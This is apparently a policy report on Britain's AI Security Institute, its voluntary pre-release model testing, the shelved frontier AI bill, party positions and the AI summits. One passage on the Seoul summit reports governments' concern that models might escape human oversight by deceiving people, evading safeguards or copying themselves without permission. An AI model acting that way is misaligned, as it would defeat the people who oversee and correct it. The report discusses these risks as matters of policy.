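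The table doesn't divide staff or money by subject, so it can't settle Khlaaf's point about defence. The Institute's known work since then, on cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy risks, overlaps with the interests of defence officials, but finding out what models can do is different from preparing them for military use. Khlaaf is right about the Institute's new partners, but there is little evidence that its purpose has changed.

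Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with the harms the AI Security Institute was dropping. Later evidence mostly supports him. In the part of its 2025–26 annual report on technology people can trust, DSIT described its work on online safety, cyber security, the AI Security Institute and backup systems for satellite timing, but no work on bias. Kyle had promised Onwurah that other parts of his department were handling bias. A year later the department had little to show on the subject, though some of the work may have continued under the government's assurance programme.

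Meyer also linked the new name to Donald Trump's return to the White House, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration that same week. The American institute dropped "safety" from its own name a few months later. The timing makes some American influence plausible, but the continuing work on loss of control suggests that the British scientists did not change what they tested to please Washington.

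Favourable accounts of the change came mostly from people inside the Institute or responsible for it. Adam Beaumont (2025), the Institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. "Sharpened" fits the record fairly well, because the Institute dropped two subjects, added crime, and kept weapons and loss of control. "Accelerated" may also be true, but the public counts are too coarse to confirm it.

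Outsiders have also praised the Institute's work, though they don't attribute its success to the new name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the Institute "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it found in models before release and Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. The Institute has also drawn skilled engineers into government for less pay than companies offer. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

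The Institute's leaders and advisers also stayed close to the prime minister. At the end of 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, a role Clifford had once held. In November 2026, after the July move to the prime minister's office, the Institute's two directors wrote directly to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

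The July reorganisation also went some way towards the independence Khlaaf had demanded. Computer Weekly reported that the Sovereign AI unit, which had negotiated the Anthropic agreement, would move to the new business department. The unit that courts AI companies and the body that tests their models now sit in separate parts of government, but the separation is incomplete because Narayan is the AI minister in both.

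### How voluntary access works

The Institute's resources limit how many tests it can run, but developers decide which models it can test and what to fix afterwards. Its researchers look for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had shared systems with government researchers at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

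Narayan told parliament in March 2026 that the Institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then dealt with before release. According to DSIT, access agreements are in place with the major frontier developers. Companies get testing by experts in weapons and cyberattacks, and can say that a government body has examined their model.

Cavanaugh and Singer compare this work to crash-testing a car. The comparison fits the method but overstates the Institute's authority, since a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model and an AI developer does not. If a company declines to take part, the Institute can ask again, ministers can press the company, or the Institute can test the public version after release, if there is one. The Institute cannot delay the release, fine the developer or force it to hand over the model.

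In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described what voluntary cooperation does not guarantee. Companies do not have to provide models before release or disclose incidents. If a company thinks a model is safe and the Institute disagrees, nobody can make the company act. The committee praised the Institute's "invaluable work" and listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in British policy.

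Ministers had declined to close this gap. Asked in July 2025 about giving the Institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach leaves out the models the Institute works on, because it examines them before anyone uses them. The statute Labour had promised for the Institute had not appeared.

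The Institute itself has not publicly asked to become an enforcer. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, its staff wrote that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". They preferred to work with companies on good practice that might later become formal technical standards. This is sensible, since engineers talk more freely to researchers than to inspectors. But the staff also acknowledged that risks are now "emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Tests shortly before release come too late to catch those risks, and the Institute needs even more cooperation from companies to examine development than it has had so far.

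### The Mythos models, tested and untested

The Institute had Anthropic's first Mythos model before its release, but Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the Institute a few months later. Cavanaugh and Singer write that no other body outside the United States had the first model before release. That model, released in the first half of 2026, was so capable at cyberattacks that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about it, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

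Ministers emphasised this in Parliament. In May one told the Commons that the Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Mythos (Westminster Brief). In June another told the Lords that the Institute had been among a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, a second Anthropic model, and that the tests had identified risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

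Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and the Institute had not tested it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of pre-release testing. Only American organisations had vetted the model, which Anthropic designed for cyber security and the life sciences and did not release to the general public.

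Anthropic wrote that the new model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access. Over the summer the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation, after the Commerce Department warned that users could bypass its safeguards. So Anthropic had some reason to be careful about sending a newer model abroad, even to a friendly government's laboratory.

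The Cabinet Office replied only that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". eWeek noted that neither side had said whether British researchers would get the model later. In the same week, the Institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated as a "critical" cyber security risk. The Institute therefore still had some access, but the two leading companies had treated it differently. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

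MPs, meanwhile, had trouble getting a meeting with the Institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the committee that later wrote *Guardrails for growth*, complained to Henry de Zoete, by then the Institute's director. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) says the committee had asked in July to meet the Institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and waited almost two months for a proper reply. The Institute then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

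Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and wanted an answer by 15 September. His letter, which did not concern Mythos 5.1, shows a drawback of running the Institute without an act of Parliament. No statute sets out its duties to MPs, so they must ask for its attention.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the Institute regained access 17 days after the Politico report, following lobbying by Narayan. Stan quotes him as "very confident" that the Institute would be able to test the latest models. Pressed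 by a reporter on how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

This episode is weak evidence that Labour had demoted safety, because the Institute kept its budget and staff, ministers fought to restore its access, and the request to withhold the models came from another government. It is stronger evidence that the Institute had little power despite its resources. British ministers had praised its special access for nearly two years without securing it in law, so when Washington objected, they could rely only on persuasion.

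A law might not have secured the Institute's access either. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, which would put real pressure on a company that merely found the tests inconvenient. But Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, and a developer would very likely obey an instruction from the White House over a conflicting British law. The committee conceded that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's legal reach.

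On 3 December 2026, Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told a Conservative MP that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not say whether the Institute had ever received Mythos 5.1.

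## Labour's postponed frontier AI bill and the opposition parties

The Institute had no legal right to examine models because Labour never introduced the law it had promised. The party's 2024 manifesto, quoted in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Ministers addressed deepfakes in the Crime and Policing Bill, but they had not introduced a bill on the most powerful models by the time Starmer left office in July 2026.

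Labour had already softened its promise by the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for the parliamentary session. Edwards and Bond write in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The government listed no AI bill for that session. Nine days later Kyle said the government was still committed to a law and would "shortly" launch a consultation.

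Labour's planned bill was fairly modest. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* lists two aims, based on press reports: to make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, and to turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, further from ministers' daily control. Kyle also wanted to require frontier companies to release their safety data.

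The proposed bill would have required little of the companies that they had not already agreed to. Drafting it would still have taken some work, because a law must define which models count as the most powerful and how much testing is enough, while a voluntary pledge can leave both vague. But Labour had a very large majority in the Commons and two years to write the definitions.

### Five postponements and their reasons

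Lawyers first expected the bill in March 2025, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025). In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it until the summer. According to unnamed Labour sources, ministers wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government remained publicly committed to the bill.

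By the summer, ministers were planning a more comprehensive bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted material. Chambers reported that it would have to wait until at least the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026. The change tied a measure that the companies had mostly accepted to the most bitter dispute in British AI policy, over which ministers had just spent months fighting the House of Lords. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said that summer that the government remained committed to AI legislation. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney pointed out in PoliticsHome that Kyle had used the same sentence a year earlier.

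Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and the commitment soon weakened. On 3 December she told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session due to start in mid-2026. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that she preferred narrower laws on particular issues, such as protecting children online.

That was an odd reason for dropping the frontier rules, since Labour had never promised an overarching bill. Its manifesto pledged a narrow law on a particular problem, aimed at a handful of companies. Kyle's department had made that law part of a much bigger bill, so when Kendall gave up the bill, she dropped the manifesto pledge too and did not have to explain why.

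In January 2026 Narayan answered a written question about the bill by saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions (Parallel Parliament). In March he said that the Institute needed no further statutory powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, took this as a sign that ministers now worried more about Britain's own AI capabilities than about the risks of the technology. Parliament can pass an emergency law in days, but someone must first draft a workable one, and this government had gone 20 months without publishing a consultation.

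The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the bill "conspicuously absent", and DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) noted that ministers had chosen to put AI measures into laws for particular sectors. Ministers did announce a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create regulatory sandboxes of the kind Clifford had recommended. According to Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026), industry groups liked the idea but said they still lacked clarity about regulation more broadly.

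Fear of angering the Trump administration can't fully explain why Labour postponed the bill. In June 2026 the government banned under-16s from social media, going further than Australia had, and the American embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms (Chatham House). Ministers were willing to annoy the administration over children's safety, which parents ask their MPs about, but few constituents ask about pre-release testing of AI models.

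The Guardian reported that work within government on making such testing compulsory lapsed during Starmer's last months. If that account is right, no minister had to announce a decision that the opposition could attack.

The transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) contains the best defence of doing without a law, which Narayan gave on 8 July 2026, twelve days before Burnham became prime minister. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States got pre-release access to models through a statutory requirement. Britain, he argued, had access to the leading models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because it had built a team that the companies found worth working with, and any new arrangement had to secure access at least as well. He did not rule out a statutory footing "at some point".

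This is a reasonable argument, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, still made a version of it that December, warning that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it passed a testing law (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). But the argument holds only while the companies keep cooperating. Narayan himself described Britain's access as "very tenuous". Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the Institute.

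### The end of the department that was drafting the bill

Burnham abolished DSIT as soon as he took office. Sunak had created the department in 2023, and it had been responsible for frontier AI legislation ever since. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and most digital policy went to the culture department. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, listed AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the Institute as moving to the Cabinet Office, but did not mention legislation on frontier models.

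In September ministers admitted that they had yet to assign a "small number of policy areas" to a department, and some staff still did not know where they would work. By then, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, the business department had AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the prime minister's office had the Institute. A frontier bill would therefore probably need agreement between the two, whereas under DSIT one secretary of state had been in charge of both areas.

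None of the explanations for the change had much to do with safety. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* traced the idea to the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said it came from the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, and that officials at the centre of government had resented losing their digital teams to DSIT in 2024. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, argued that science and technology should be part of every department's work instead of an isolated issue. Before the handover, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* had reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself and thought the government was already getting a lot right.

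Critics mostly complained about lost time. One peer said that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Two industry groups, techUK and Startup Coalition, had warned that breaking up DSIT would, among other things, slow the work of the Institute. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, that DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation and that the AI minister now had to answer to two departments. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, worried that the departments taking over might lack the capacity to give technology enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

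As of July 2026, Burnham had given no sign that he wanted a frontier bill. There was still some reason for hope, since a prime minister who wanted one would now have the country's best testers working in his own office. The bill had lost its drafting department two months after it was left out of the King's Speech, but probably nobody connected the two events.

### What the opposition parties did

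The missing bill should have been easy for opposition parties to attack, because Labour had made a specific promise and then missed its own dates for keeping it. The public also seemed to favour regulation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and 90 percent wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. Only nine percent trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. People who support regulation in a poll may never think about it when they vote, but no party had much reason to fear losing votes by calling for the bill.

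Tucker (2024) compared the party manifestos in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, and only Labour's had a pledge aimed at the companies with the most powerful models. The Liberal Democrats and Greens wanted Britain to regulate AI within European and international frameworks. The Conservatives wanted freer innovation, which they said went together with global leadership on safety. The Scottish National Party (SNP) wanted investment in AI and open, ethical use of it in public services. Reform UK's manifesto had nothing on AI.

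#### The Conservatives

The Conservatives attacked Labour for the delay without saying that they wanted the bill. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI safety*, their spokesman Ben Spencer called the government "completely inconsistent" on AI legislation. He quoted the manifesto and complained that Kendall had suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. (Hersey's report of her evidence covers only the next session.)

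Spencer objected to the uncertainty, which he said undermined business confidence and discouraged investment. He did not say whether he wanted ministers to end it by passing the bill or by formally dropping it, but he warned against following the European Union. He pressed Narayan on chatbots and on deepfakes in elections, and asked what the government was doing to help the AI industry grow, including on access to training data. On the most extreme dangers, he thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI.

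Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, was clearer, telling a conference in Westminster on 6 July 2026 that Britain must not "overregulate to the point where the companies don't even come here". She said of AI that "the cat's out of the bag" and "we can't control it". Her main demands were cheaper energy for industry and better capital markets (Koopman 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). British AI companies had just raised a record $12.6 billion in six months.

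Britain had no law on developing frontier models when she said this, so on frontier AI, at least, she was warning against rules that Labour had already shelved. Her remarks also moved her party away from its position in February 2024, when Conservative ministers wrote that every country would eventually need legislation. Two days after her speech, at the hearing where Narayan defended voluntary testing, the Conservative MP John Cooper asked ministers about productivity, wages and how to be "bold without being reckless" (Business and Trade Committee).

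#### The Liberal Democrats

The Liberal Democrats did ask for the bill. In the December debate their technology spokesperson, Victoria Collins, asked Narayan when it would come to Parliament, and he replied that he could not predict future sessions. Collins also wanted an international AI safety agency, possibly with its headquarters in Britain, and a digital bill of rights. She thought renaming the Institute had undermined both safety and security.

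Most of Collins's speech was about chatbots, deepfakes and fraud, and a law on those subjects would not necessarily cover an unreleased model. Olney had been more specific in her article that September, in which she called for statutory powers for the Institute and quoted Kyle's warning that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". She had also asked in a written question when the consultation on frontier AI would come out, and received a general statement about regulators without a date.

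At the July 2026 hearing another Liberal Democrat, Charlie Maynard, asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that the Institute had no authority to demand models before release. He overstated the problem when he said it was therefore not testing any of them. He made a stronger complaint that the Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that the testing was inadequate and offered the committee more detail.

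The party had 72 MPs after the 2024 election, which made it a significant opposition voice. But it was rather quiet, and ministers could give it the same answer every time.

#### Reform UK, the Greens and the SNP

There is little on record from the smaller parties. When Narayan closed the December debate, he replied by name to MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, Plaid Cymru and the Democratic Unionists, and to the independent MP who had called the debate. He mentioned nobody from Reform, the Greens or the SNP.

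One 90-minute debate is weak evidence about Reform, the Greens and the SNP, which won five, four and nine seats in 2024, because parties that small have to miss most of what happens in Parliament. The Greens and the SNP had favoured some AI regulation in their manifestos. Reform did not speak in the debate and had also said nothing on the subject at the election.

### Dissent inside Parliament

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, made the most precise request for the postponed bill in the December debate, asking for a timeline and for compulsory evaluations of frontier models before release. She also said she did not fully agree with ministers that the companies were keeping their international commitments. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had called the debate with help from the campaign group PauseAI, wanted the parties to write a bill together. The motion stated only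 that the House had considered AI safety, and MPs agreed to it without a vote.

That month the campaign group ControlAI brought together more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. DSIT replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

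The two Houses have more than 1,400 members between them, so the great majority did not sign, and signing did not oblige anybody to vote against their party. Still, the campaign shows that concern about frontier AI crossed party lines. A minister who wanted to legislate could have found allies in every part of the House of Lords, and probably some on the Conservative benches of the Commons.

#### Lord Holmes's bill

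Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own AI bill in the 2023 to 2024 session, but it fell when Sunak called the election. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025 (Kennedys' *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*), around the time Labour's bill had been due. It got no further than its first reading, when a bill is formally introduced without debate (RPC's *Part 1*).

Holmes's bill would have put principles such as transparency and accountability into law and created a central AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators (Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation*). It mainly responded to the non-binding principles in the 2023 white paper and was not a substitute for what Labour had promised. A coordinating authority might have helped with a biased recruitment tool that fell between two regulators, but it would not by itself have given anyone the right to test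 an unreleased model.

Politicians on all sides used "the AI Bill" to refer to three different proposals. Labour's pledge covered a few developers, Holmes's bill covered the whole economy, and Kyle's comprehensive version would have covered copyright as well. MPs who asked ministers about the bill could have meant any of the three, which made the question easy to deflect.

Holmes again asked for a "cross-cutting, principles-based" law in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). He raised legislation in the Lords in November 2025, when the minister could not confirm the timing of any bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), and again on 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham took office. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that the government preferred rules specific to each context and would act if it found gaps. A peer's private bill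 rarely becomes law without government help, so its failure is little evidence of how many members agreed with him.

#### The copyright fight

In 2025, Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, wanted to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used to train their models. The bill was mostly about sharing and protecting data.

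The Lords voted her proposal into the bill, and the government used its Commons majority to remove it. Peers then added a new version. This went on through May and June, and the government lost several of the Lords votes by more than 100. The Labour MP Chris Evans later called the exchange "historic ping-pong", according to Westminster Brief. The unelected House eventually gave way, as is the convention, and the bill became law without the disclosure duty.

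Kidron and her allies did not win a legal duty on transparency, but the government dropped its original plan. In March 2026 it published a new approach to copyright, and that July a minister told the Lords that the earlier proposals had not won the support of the creative industry, the technology industry "or indeed of noble Lords".

No comparable revolt took place over frontier AI, perhaps partly because the copyright dispute had identifiable victims. In the December debate Evans, who chairs a parliamentary group for writers, said that the average British writer earns £7,000 a year and that AI developers were using pirated novels to train their models. The creative industries are also large, well organised and good at publicity. People who might one day be harmed by an untested model don't yet know it, and no trade association represents them.

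In the copyright fight, peers also had bargaining power because they could amend a government bill that ministers needed to pass. They had no frontier AI bill to delay. By not introducing one, the government avoided a defeat over its contents, though it is hard to know how much this explains the quiet in Parliament.

The copyright dispute may also have delayed the frontier AI bill. Ministers added copyright to their plans for AI legislation while they were trying to end the dispute. If they did so to placate the Lords, the peers' success on copyright contributed to the delay. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

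### Agreement, indifference and tactical silence

An opposition party that asks few questions in Parliament about a safety law may agree with the government that voluntary testing is enough, or it may have no particular view. It may also have a view but keep quiet because speaking up would upset investors, divide its MPs or commit it to a law it would later have to write. The record of questions does not show which of these reasons applies.

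A vote would help to distinguish agreement with the government from indifference or tactical silence. If MPs had voted on a simple clause requiring frontier developers to submit models for testing, a party that agreed with the government would have told its members to oppose it. An indifferent party might have given them a free vote or stayed away. Tactical silence would be harder to detect, since a party could still abstain and blame the drafting. MPs never had such a vote on Labour's bill because ministers never introduced it.

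The next best evidence would be how the parties used their own time in Parliament. Opposition parties choose what the Commons debates on a limited number of days, and their leaders get a few questions to the prime minister each week. Comparing how often each party used these for frontier AI and for energy prices or data centres would show how much it cared about frontier AI. Written questions are less useful for this because MPs can ask as many as they like with almost no effort.

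Identifying tactical silence with any confidence would require evidence such as shadow cabinet papers, notes of meetings with AI companies, or memoirs. Without these, the best clue is how a party behaves when events suddenly make the subject important. A party that really agreed with voluntary testing should still defend it. An indifferent party will need time to work out a position, while one that had kept quiet for tactical reasons may produce a detailed policy within days.

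Judging by what was public by July 2026, the Conservatives came closest to agreeing with the government. Badenoch's stated reason for resisting regulation was much the same as the government's reason for delay. Spencer's speech seven months earlier looks more tactical, because he could accuse Labour of breaking its promise without committing to keep it himself. The Liberal Democrats disagreed publicly with the government, but not often enough to trouble it. Reform was most likely indifferent, though the evidence is little more than a manifesto with nothing on the subject. The Greens and the SNP are harder to place, because both had favoured some kind of regulation but had too few MPs to make much of it.

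## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Paris and New Delhi

Apart from the Institute, Britain's best-known contribution to AI safety was the series of international summits that Sunak started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. None of the texts that governments signed at them is legally binding, so the summits are mostly evidence of what governments said. But governments and companies also made a few specific promises that can be checked against what they later did.

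| Summit | Host government | Who signed the main texts | Severe risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain, Conservative | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea, conservative, with Britain | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
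| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, centrist, with India as co-chair | About 60 governments and organisations, including China; not the US or Britain | None |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India, Hindu nationalist right | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, Britain and China | None |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The idea of a British summit predated Sunak's government. Ritchie and colleagues trace it to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 proposed holding a meeting in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. The meeting took place four years late and was mainly about frontier AI.

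*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or because systems do not follow human intentions. The governments at Bletchley Park were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies at home, while accepting that national approaches would differ. They planned to meet again in 2024 but set no other dates.

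The Bletchley Declaration was the first major statement on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. It also covered much besides danger, including health, education, clean energy and the needs of developing countries.

A smaller group, which did not include China, went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

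The Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its name. Leaders there described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government. Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol, the conservative president of South Korea, chaired the leaders' session. On the summit's second day, Sunak called an election, which he lost.

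The Seoul summit added innovation to the agenda, but ministers there were more precise about severe risk than they had been at Bletchley Park. They wrote that a model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. Leaders also planned a network of national AI safety institutes that would share tests and technical methods.

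Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep models below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

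That last promise went beyond anything in British law, then or later. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them, consulting governments only "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

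Most of the best-known developers had published a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit, though Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. Mistral, France's leading developer, had not published one.

### Paris and the change from Safety to Action

France had settled on the new name, the AI Action Summit, well before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. Leaders used it in the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the Conservatives still governed Britain.

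The French government organised the Paris summit around five themes, which Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and international governance. Frontier safety, the main subject at Bletchley Park, became part of the trust theme.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written before the Paris summit, urged governments to keep the summits focused on advanced AI because no other international forum was devoted to it. Its 30 authors included Bengio and Henry de Zoete, who later became the Institute's director. The paper warned that the French approach, though it might include more people, could draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media.

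One proposal was to split the summits into two tracks. In the first, countries with advanced AI industries and the leading AI companies would discuss how to govern the most capable systems. In the second, a larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. France could have covered its five themes in the second track without giving up the first.

The Paris summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories promised to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, study the effects on jobs and make AI more energy-efficient. On safety, they commended the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The statement did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

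Down To Earth counted 58 countries among the signatories, while the published list has 61 names. The EU's member states had approved the text before the summit opened, despite the missing passages on severe risk. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. Those delegations represented governments led by Socialists in Spain, Social Democrats in Germany and the nationalist right in Italy and Hungary.

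#### The money

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France on the eve of the summit. Much of the money was to come from abroad and pay for data centres. The United Arab Emirates was expected to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a very large computing campus. Macron compared the total, adjusted for France's size, with Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre programme that Trump had presented at the White House three weeks earlier.

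Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of this, and €20 billion was for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models.

These totals are intended spending, much of it private, so they are open to the same doubts as the investment figures for Britain's AI Growth Zones. A group of governments, foundations and companies also started Current AI, a body with $400 million to fund AI in the public interest. This was an achievement of the wider agenda, although the money was less than half a percent of the sum Macron had announced for France.

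#### The speeches

Macron used the summit to promote France as a place to build AI. Playing on Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he said France could offer "plug, baby, plug" because of its nuclear power stations. He promised to build data centres as quickly as France had restored Notre-Dame cathedral, which took five years, and said Europe had to simplify its rules and catch up with the rest of the world. But he also argued for international rules, saying people would not accept AI without trust.

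Von der Leyen said Europe had not lost the AI race, which was "far from being over". She defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, which would spare companies from following 27 national sets. She also promised to cut red tape, and that promise led to changes in the AI Act.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, said more bluntly that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules because the rules would hurt their smaller competitors.

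That suspicion is reasonable, because a big company can afford a compliance department and a start-up often can't. It is a weaker objection to rules for frontier models, since only a handful of companies can afford to train one and a law could exempt everybody else, as Labour's promised bill would have done.

All three leaders wanted more investment and fewer obstacles to it, but they disagreed about whether rules were an obstacle. Macron and von der Leyen said sensible rules would help people trust and use AI, while Vance wanted other countries to deregulate. None of them made severe risk a main theme.

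### The British and American refusals

The United States gave no detailed public explanation for declining to sign. Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons, and it suggests that the administration objected to international rules in general. The administration probably disliked the statement's title as well, since Trump's officials were removing the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" from American policy.

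Britain's reasons were quite different. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. The spokesperson added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cyber security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

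Many observers nevertheless treated the two refusals as one event. It was easy to see them this way because Kyle renamed the Institute three days later. Full Fact said that Britain risked undercutting its credibility as a leader in safe AI. Starmer had sent Kyle to Paris in his place.

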